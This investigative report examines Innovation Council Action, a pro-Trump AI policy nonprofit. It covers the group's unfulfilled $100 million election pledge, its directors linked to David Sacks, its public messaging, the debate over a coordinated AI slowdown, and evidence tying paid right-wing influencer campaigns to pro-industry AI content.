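Gantt is also the treasurer of MAGA Inc., the super PAC that Budowich used to run, and he signed its latest FEC report on December 3. That shared role is weaker evidence of Budowich's influence than it first appears, because a treasurer doesn't need any say over strategy. A treasurer is legally responsible for safeguarding a committee's funds and filing accurate reports on time, according to the law firm Venable's guide *Setting Up and Operating a Federal Super PAC* (2026), and a committee cannot take in or spend money without one. MAGA Inc.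 gives its address as care of Bulldog Compliance, in Beverly, Massachusetts, which suggests that it pays specialists to do this work. Gantt may have handled the paperwork for both groups without choosing how either would use its money.

In mid-June, less than five months before the midterms, the group's spokesperson denied that the $100 million had ever been tied to the closed PAC, but said in the same reply that reporting on the group's "spending and structure remains accurate". So the group was still standing by the reported plan, which included $100 million and probably a super PAC. No such super PAC is known to have appeared.

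### The searches of June and November

Transformer searched federal and state records for its June 17 article and found no direct spending by Innovation Council Action on federal elections and no donations from it to federal committees. It also found no record of the group buying ads on Meta's or Google's platforms. It said the group might be waiting for the general election, when it would know who the Republican candidates were.

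On November 6, three days after the vote, Hashim wrote that the money "never materialized" and that he could find no record of the group donating to other PACs.

This is strong evidence about direct spending, because the 48-hour and 24-hour deadlines for reporting pre-election advertising had passed by November 6. These reports often become public well before the donors' names do. In early July, the database of Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed listed $20.8 million in spending by Public First's super PACs but only $9.2 million raised, probably because donations are reported on a slower schedule.

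The evidence on gifts to other committees is weaker, for the same reason. Committees had until early December to disclose money they received after October 14. If Innovation Council Action gave to a super PAC in the last three weeks of the campaign, Hashim could not have seen it.

MAGA Inc. was an obvious candidate for such a gift, given its ties to Budowich and Gantt. Its post-election report, *FEC Form 3X* (2026), shows that the super PAC took in $9.9 million from October 15 to November 23. Even if all of that had come from Innovation Council Action, which nothing suggests, it would be about a tenth of the pledge. MAGA Inc. already had $164 million in mid-October, spent most of it on the last stretch of the campaign, and brought its total spending to about $471 million, according to Greenwood (2026), in *How MAGA Inc. Spent Its Money in the Final Weeks*.

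The nonprofit could still appear as a donor in the post-election reports that other super PACs filed at about the same time, since neither of Transformer's searches covered them. PaidForPolitics' *Late money* lists two Louisiana House districts that still have runoffs, on December 12. Any spending there would appear in public filings within a day.

A tax return would show more than any of these reports, but no return from Innovation Council Action is known to be public. A 2025 return would cover only the months before the launch, though it could show how much the group raised in late 2025, when Macias reported that fundraising had begun. If the group's accounts follow the calendar year, it cannot file a 2026 return until 2027.

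### What the searches could have missed

Issue advertising is the largest gap in the public records. In July 2026, for example, Public First Action launched more than $7 million in advertising to support conservative politicians who favored AI regulation, including Senators Josh Hawley and Tom Cotton, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). Groups normally do not report such advertising to the FEC, and the public knows the amount because Public First Action gave it to a reporter.

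Innovation Council Action could have run a similar campaign for Trump's AI framework without disclosing the cost. Transformer's check of Meta and Google makes a large online campaign before mid-June unlikely. The check would not have picked up television, radio, mail or payments to people who post on social media. Hashim did not say that he repeated the check in November.

Public records of spending on state elections are also patchy, because each state has its own reporting rules. These elections matter especially to AI groups because many of the laws the industry dislikes come from state legislatures. The Texas Tribune reported, for example, that a PAC backed by Meta was active in state-level primaries in Texas. Transformer consulted state records in June but did not list the states.

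Budowich's allies could also have given directly to a super PAC with an unrelated name, whose advertisements would not necessarily have revealed the link to AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative outlet Bellingcat and found that advertisements paid for by AI groups often do not mention AI. One super PAC praised a Democrat in Utah who "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Both super PACs got their money from Leading the Future.

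Alternatively, the nonprofit could have given money to a second nonprofit, which then gave it to a super PAC. FEC records would show only the second nonprofit's name.

A secret campaign would have made little sense, however. The group wanted politicians to believe that it would reward those who supported Trump on AI and punish those who did not, which works only if they know where the money comes from. The group may have hidden a few million dollars in election spending, but it is much less likely to have hidden anything close to $100 million. It could have hidden more spending on advocacy, but its known activities, such as sponsoring a policy event with Breitbart News in August, do not suggest a budget of that size.

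### What the other AI groups spent

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, citing a tracker run by Molly White. White's own post-election article, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), puts combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million. Crypto accounts for $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI.

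Totals for individual networks are less complete. The table gives the most recent figures and the period that each one covers.

| Group | Election spending on record | Period covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's super PACs | About $35 million | To early July, plus the general election | Citation Needed, Stan |
| Public First's super PACs | At least $20.8 million | To early July | Citation Needed |
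| Meta's committees | At least $1.9 million | To June 22 | *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026) |
| Innovation Council Action and Innovation Council PAC | None found | To November 6 | Hashim |

The figure for Leading the Future combines an early July count of $24.7 million with the roughly $10 million it spent on the general election. It leaves out primaries held later in the summer, so the true total is probably somewhat higher. Sledge found that the Leading the Future and Public First networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries. Adding Leading the Future's general election spending brings the two networks' total to at least $60 million.

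Meta's total is the least reliable because it comes from a tracker with no named author and stops more than four months before the election. Meta had put $65 million into its committees by March, so the committees may have spent far more by November. Some of that spending would be outside federal records because Meta is also interested in state politics.

Reported totals for Leading the Future's fundraising never agreed. Koltai writes that the network received $125 million and that its main super PAC had spent about $52 million by early November. That should have left more than $70 million, but according to Stan the network ended the cycle with just over $20 million. The $75.8 million that Citation Needed counted in July fits the spending and the final balance much better.

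Public First Action, another 501(c)(4), is the closest comparison for Innovation Council Action. Its payments for election work show up clearly in FEC records. Koltai found that its three super PACs reported receiving $1 million, $15.4 million and $7.9 million from it, or $24.3 million in all. Much of the network's money went to supporting Alex Bores in his New York primary, about $15 million according to Stan.

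The donors behind the $24.3 million are harder to identify. Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million, but Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using its money on elections. If that condition applied to the full $40 million, other donors must have paid for the transfers, and the super PACs' reports do not name them. Innovation Council Action could have kept its donors private in the same way and still put money into races, so its legal form does not explain its absence from the FEC's records.

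The group may have failed to raise the money, or it may have decided that spending it on elections would not help. The second explanation is plausible for the autumn, when other AI groups were also holding back. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 percent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, and campaign finance observers told him that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future did spend heavily on one competitive race, South Carolina's Senate election, where it put $4.8 million into supporting Darline Graham, a Republican. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. On the same night, voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

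Public opinion explains less about the spring and early summer, when rival groups were spending tens of millions of dollars on primaries and Innovation Council Action still stood by its plan. Primaries were also the natural place to use a scorecard of loyalty to Trump's AI agenda, because Republican voters could replace a disloyal lawmaker without giving the seat to a Democrat.

### The directors

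The Utah filing that Hashim reported in November is the best available evidence of who legally controls the nonprofit. Two of the three directors it lists, Mark Woolway and Brian Murray, are executives at Sacks's firm, and Budowich is not among the three.

The directors of a nonprofit corporation normally have the final say over its budget and officers. With two of the three votes, Woolway and Murray could in principle decide any question together, including whether Budowich stays. He may be an officer, an employee or a consultant, but someone who leads a group in public without a seat on its board usually answers to the board.

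The board may do very little. Directors of small advocacy groups sometimes leave decisions to whoever runs the group day to day, and the filing does not show how often these three meet or what they have approved.

The board also seems to have changed during the year. Gantt was a director in the spring, according to Transformer, but he is not among the three directors in the later filing. If he was there mainly to handle paperwork, his replacement by two of Sacks's colleagues and a fundraiser may mean that the group's real backers had joined the board. The change does not show that Budowich lost influence, because he isn't known to have been a director.

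Craft Ventures denied being a donor or otherwise involved, but its denial does not cover Sacks himself, who could have given his own money or asked Woolway and Murray to join. It seems unlikely that he played no part when the firm's president and its chief operating officer both joined the board of a group he endorsed. Hashim fairly called the filing the clearest sign yet of Sacks's ties to the group. The White House did not respond to Hashim's questions.

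The third director, Chris Applegate, appears to be the founder of GrigsbyApplegate, a political consulting and fundraising firm. JD Vance listed him as part of his finance team while running for the Senate in 2022, and The New York Times reported in April 2026 that Applegate "oversees" Vance's donor relationships. Those contacts would clearly be useful to a group that needed to raise $100 million. Applegate's position as a director does not show that Vance had any role in the group or that any of Vance's donors gave to it.

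The group has directors from Sacks's firm and Vance's fundraising operation, so on paper it looks like a project of one faction within Trump's coalition, though the filing does not show who funds it.

### The lobbyist

Hashim reported that Nicholas Elliott, the group's director of government affairs, registered as a federal lobbyist in late October 2026, seven months after the launch. The group may have done little direct lobbying before then, although it could have campaigned for Trump's framework through advertisements and social media without registering anyone. The registration suggests the group was preparing for the next stage of the fight in Congress over a national AI law.

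Organizations that employ their own lobbyists must generally file quarterly reports with Congress that list the issues they lobbied on and estimate what they spent. The report for the last quarter of 2026, due in January 2027, could contain the first official figure for any spending by Innovation Council Action, though it would cover only the group's federal lobbying.

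## The group's public messages and its links to paid influencers

Innovation Council Action says it is dedicated to "eliminating red tape" so that American AI companies can innovate, Hashim reported. To make this case, it has mostly posted other people's material, including Trump White House documents on its website and videos of Sacks and other skeptics of AI regulation on social media. The bluntest known statements of its own were on web pages that later went offline.

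### The "hoaxes" pages

At the end of March 2026 the group had a bare public website. Popular Information found that it had also created a series of pages calling three concerns about AI "hoaxes": that it will take people's jobs, that data centers use too much energy, and that the technology is unsafe. The pages were already offline, but Bing's search index still had a record of them.

Popular Information quoted only the word "hoaxes" from the pages, so it is unknown whether they made a reasoned case that forecasts of mass unemployment are exaggerated or offered little more than slogans. It is also unclear who wrote them, how long they were online and why they came down. The group had announced itself only two days before the article, so the pages may have been drafts that someone put on a live site too early. Even in a draft, though, "hoaxes" implies that the people raising the concern are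 deceiving the public, not just that they are wrong.

The word "hoax" did not fit well with Trump's own position on energy. In his State of the Union address, weeks before the group's launch, he had announced a "Rate Payer Protection Pledge" that called on technology companies to build their own power plants to offset electricity prices around data centers. By asking for the pledge, Trump had treated higher electricity bills as a real concern. That would have been a good reason for a pro-Trump group to drop the pages, though the group has not given a reason. Khoo, who works on climate disinformation at Friends of the Earth, was skeptical of the industry's promises in *The Great Green AI Hoax Machine* and used "hoax" for the claim that AI is good for the environment.

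### The Breitbart event

In August 2026 the group sponsored an AI policy event with Breitbart News, a right-wing populist outlet. The speakers included Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Budowich, who said that technology companies should listen to communities about electricity and water. Budowich also talked about China and jobs.

His comment on electricity and water was far more sympathetic than calling concerns about energy a hoax. It also required little of the group, since companies can listen to a town's complaints and still build the data center, and Budowich was not proposing a rule that would stop them. Trump's plan for federal preemption spared most state laws on data centers, so Budowich could sympathize with a data center's neighbors without weakening the plan.

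Breitbart's audience probably mattered too. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that much of the MAGA movement favored AI regulation. The article was about an executive order that Trump had dropped after a last-minute push by Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The order would have let companies volunteer their most advanced models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Breitbart's audience likely included Trump supporters who disagreed with Sacks about regulation, and calling their concerns a hoax would have been unlikely to persuade them.

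But the audience cannot be the whole explanation, because the pages had disappeared more than four months before the event. Someone had apparently decided by March that they should not be public. On energy, the group changed its tone and perhaps its judgment of what voters would accept, but there is no sign that it changed its policy. On jobs, too little of the earlier text survives for a comparison. On safety, the group was as dismissive in the autumn as the word "hoaxes" suggests it had been in the spring.

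The message about China hardly changed after Budowich spoke of an AI race at the launch. In June, Sacks warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and could lose its lead by overregulating, according to *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

Build American AI, the nonprofit tied to Leading the Future, was paying social media creators to spread a similar message. A staffer at SM4, the marketing agency running that campaign, told WIRED that the client wanted "a push to mention China and America and why beating China is so important," in an article that Tech Oversight (2026) reproduced. The sample text for creators included a warning that China could get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs. With this argument, opponents of regulation can acknowledge people's fears about jobs and privacy while blaming a foreign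 rival for them. But a narrow lead over China does not show which rules would slow American companies down. A duty to publish safety information, for example, might delay them much less than a duty to get approval for every new model.

### Opposing a coordinated slowdown

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down and asked the government to exempt them from antitrust law so that they could discuss how. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to hold back their products, even for safety. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the idea. Trump rejected the three men's appeal two days later, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026).

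Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own if they thought it necessary and to stop asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He wanted product liability, the threat of lawsuits over unsafe products, to discipline the companies instead of a system of government approval. In a Bloomberg interview, he said the companies seemed to be bargaining over safety, which was their basic duty. But he called independent audits and some transparency rules a good idea, according to a Chinese-language summary, 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026).

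He was much harsher about the people raising the alarm. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure set off the new push for AI reform (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

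Innovation Council Action repeated Sacks's warning about "regulatory capture" on X. The term usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it is supposed to control, but Sacks uses it to mean that big AI companies frighten the government into adopting rules that keep smaller competitors out. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Two executives from his firm sit on the group's board, which may explain the shared wording. But he is also one of the best-known opponents of AI regulation, and a sympathetic group could have picked up the phrase without any instruction from him.

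If the government let the leading companies agree on how fast to develop AI, they might use the agreement to protect their position. Large companies can also afford lawyers and compliance staff more easily than start-ups can. Sacks has said his objection does not depend on bad motives. According to MRC Free Speech America (2026), he said Anthropic might be acting out of ideology, but that its approach would still create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome."

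His opponents have several answers:

- **A company cannot safely slow down alone.** If one developer pauses and the others continue, it loses customers and influence, and the technology arrives almost as soon. Every company might prefer a slower pace and still keep racing. Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily does not solve this problem.
- **Individual employees also want a slower pace.** Staff at AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" in their own names, according to The AI Daily Brief, which put the number at about a thousand. They may own shares in their employers, so they are not disinterested, but the statement is harder to dismiss as corporate lobbying.
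- **Safety rules need not destroy an industry.** Fortune (2026) made this point in August, when Sacks complained that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that license American drivers.
- **Anthropic says it would prefer a federal standard.** Jack Clark, one of its founders, said it had backed a California transparency law only because Congress had made no progress, as reported by The Decoder.

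Going by Clark's answer, Anthropic's position is closer to Innovation Council Action's than the talk of capture suggests. Both say they want one national standard, but they disagree about how much it should require of AI companies.

### How an investigator traced the influencers

In November 2026, Model Republic's investigation *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* suggested that right-wing influencers had been taking money to promote similar messages. It reported that over 80 influencers on X had posted links to a series of mostly pro-industry articles for more than a year. The publisher, the Midas Project, is a watchdog group critical of AI companies, but it put the data behind the investigation online so others can check the findings.

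The investigation relied on the way the links worked:

1. An influencer posted a shortened link.
2. Anyone who clicked on it usually passed, almost instantly, through an address at mycreator.studio. The address contained a code for the influencer and the campaign.
3. The reader then arrived at the article. In many cases, a tag in the article's address named "urban_legend" as the source of the visit.

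There is a strong case that Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company, ran the campaigns. Every link Model Republic found with a source named in its tags named Urban Legend. Model Republic also had older evidence connecting the company to mycreator.studio. In 2022 WIRED identified a different web domain that Urban Legend used for its campaigns, and links from that domain were already passing through mycreator.studio in 2021. One creator who used those links confirmed to WIRED that they had a contract with Urban Legend.

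The evidence that the influencers were paid is good but less direct. Under the terms in an archived copy of Urban Legend's software from December 2023, creators "will be paid fees for Conversions," which can mean clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the tracked links, including some about AI, invited followers to become paid influencers and linked to Urban Legend's site. The terms may have changed since 2023, and nobody has published payment records for the AI posts. Model Republic therefore wrote that the influencers had "likely" been paid. The headline of a later article, *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026), left out that caution, though the article's summary used "allegedly."

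Model Republic found more than 8,000 posts with these links, most of them unrelated to AI. At least two dozen campaigns were about AI, each promoting a different web page. The most common themes were that Anthropic and OpenAI were "woke" and disloyal to the administration, and that Trump was right about China and AI chips, including selling Nvidia's chips there. Only three of the promoted articles took a cautious or pro-safety view of AI. The last campaign ended on November 10, a week after the midterms.

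Some of the articles may have been bought as well. Four of the five promoted pieces from the site Trending Politics carried a "Sponsored" label. Upward News, a site that sells editorial advertisements, published an unsigned article praising the sale of Nvidia chips to China, and the first Urban Legend link to it appeared within two and a half hours. Neither outlet responded to Model Republic.

Urban Legend's involvement is weak evidence of who the client was, because the company has worked for causes across the political spectrum. Its earlier campaigns included a petition for paid medical leave, according to a 2022 WIRED article quoted in NextDraft's *Under the Influencer*. Donald Trump Jr., for whom Budowich once worked, also used to post the company's links. He stopped in November 2024, long before Innovation Council Action existed, so his posts are not evidence against the group.

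### What connects the campaigns to Innovation Council Action

The group's clearest link to paid influencers is Jordan Schachtel, its senior policy adviser. Model Republic found that some of the AI campaigns promoted his articles. Schachtel is a journalist who publishes The Dossier, a Substack newsletter, according to Improve the News' *Jordan Schachtel*. The count of more than 80 influencers covers all the AI campaigns, not just those connected to him or the group.

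These promotions have at least three possible explanations, because a tracked link to an article doesn't identify who pays for the clicks. The group may have hired Urban Legend to spread its adviser's work. Schachtel or a publisher may have paid to attract readers. Or another company or nonprofit may have liked the articles and paid to promote them.

The Midas Project also published an article on Innovation Council Action. Hashim wrote that the group regularly posts videos of Sacks, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and other skeptics of AI regulation, and that the Midas Project had compiled evidence "suggesting" that a paid influencer campaign had amplified some of the videos. This evidence points more directly to the group than the promotion of Schachtel's articles does, because few outsiders would have a reason to pay to promote its videos, though a supporter of Sacks or Nvidia could have done so.

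The evidence linking Build American AI to paid influencers is stronger than the evidence linking Innovation Council Action to them. One influencer labeled a post as an advertisement and named Build American AI. In the separate SM4 campaign, an agency employee described what Build American AI wanted, and several creators who had received similar offers confirmed the details to WIRED. No known contract, invoice or creator's statement names Innovation Council Action as a client. It probably had some role in promoting its own videos, but there is no proof that it paid for them.

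Urban Legend declined to comment to Model Republic. Innovation Council Action is not known to have replied publicly to the findings. Craft Ventures' denial did not mention influencers.

An earlier Model Republic investigation found prominent right-wing influencers attacking the AI Overwatch Act, a bill to tighten limits on exports of advanced AI chips, in posts with the same wording and typos, according to Techdirt's *Right Wing Influencers Caught Copy Pasting Identical Rants Against New AI Regulations*. The identical typos are good evidence that the influencers copied from a common text, but they don't show who wrote or paid for it. Techdirt suspected lobbying firms, not Budowich's group.

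Paid creators were common on several sides of American politics that year. *An Army of Paid Creators Is Carpeting the Web With Political Content* (Bensinger and Thompson, 2026) reports that a progressive group paid more than 100 of them up to $30 a post for videos about the cost of living. Another campaign paid people to call for tighter AI regulation. Official scrutiny has had limited results. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes a California investigation of influencers who did not disclose that Tom Steyer's campaign for governor had paid them for posts. The regulator closed the case without fines.

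At these prices, influencers would probably account for little of the promised $100 million. At $30 each, all 8,000 posts that Model Republic found would cost $240,000, and most were not about AI. Urban Legend pays for results rather than posts, so its campaigns may have cost more, but probably not tens of millions of dollars.

The group's tax return for 2026 could help show whether it was a client of Urban Legend. Nonprofits must list their five highest-paid outside contractors that received more than $100,000. Urban Legend could appear on that list if the group hired it directly and paid it enough, but not if a consulting firm hired it on the group's behalf.
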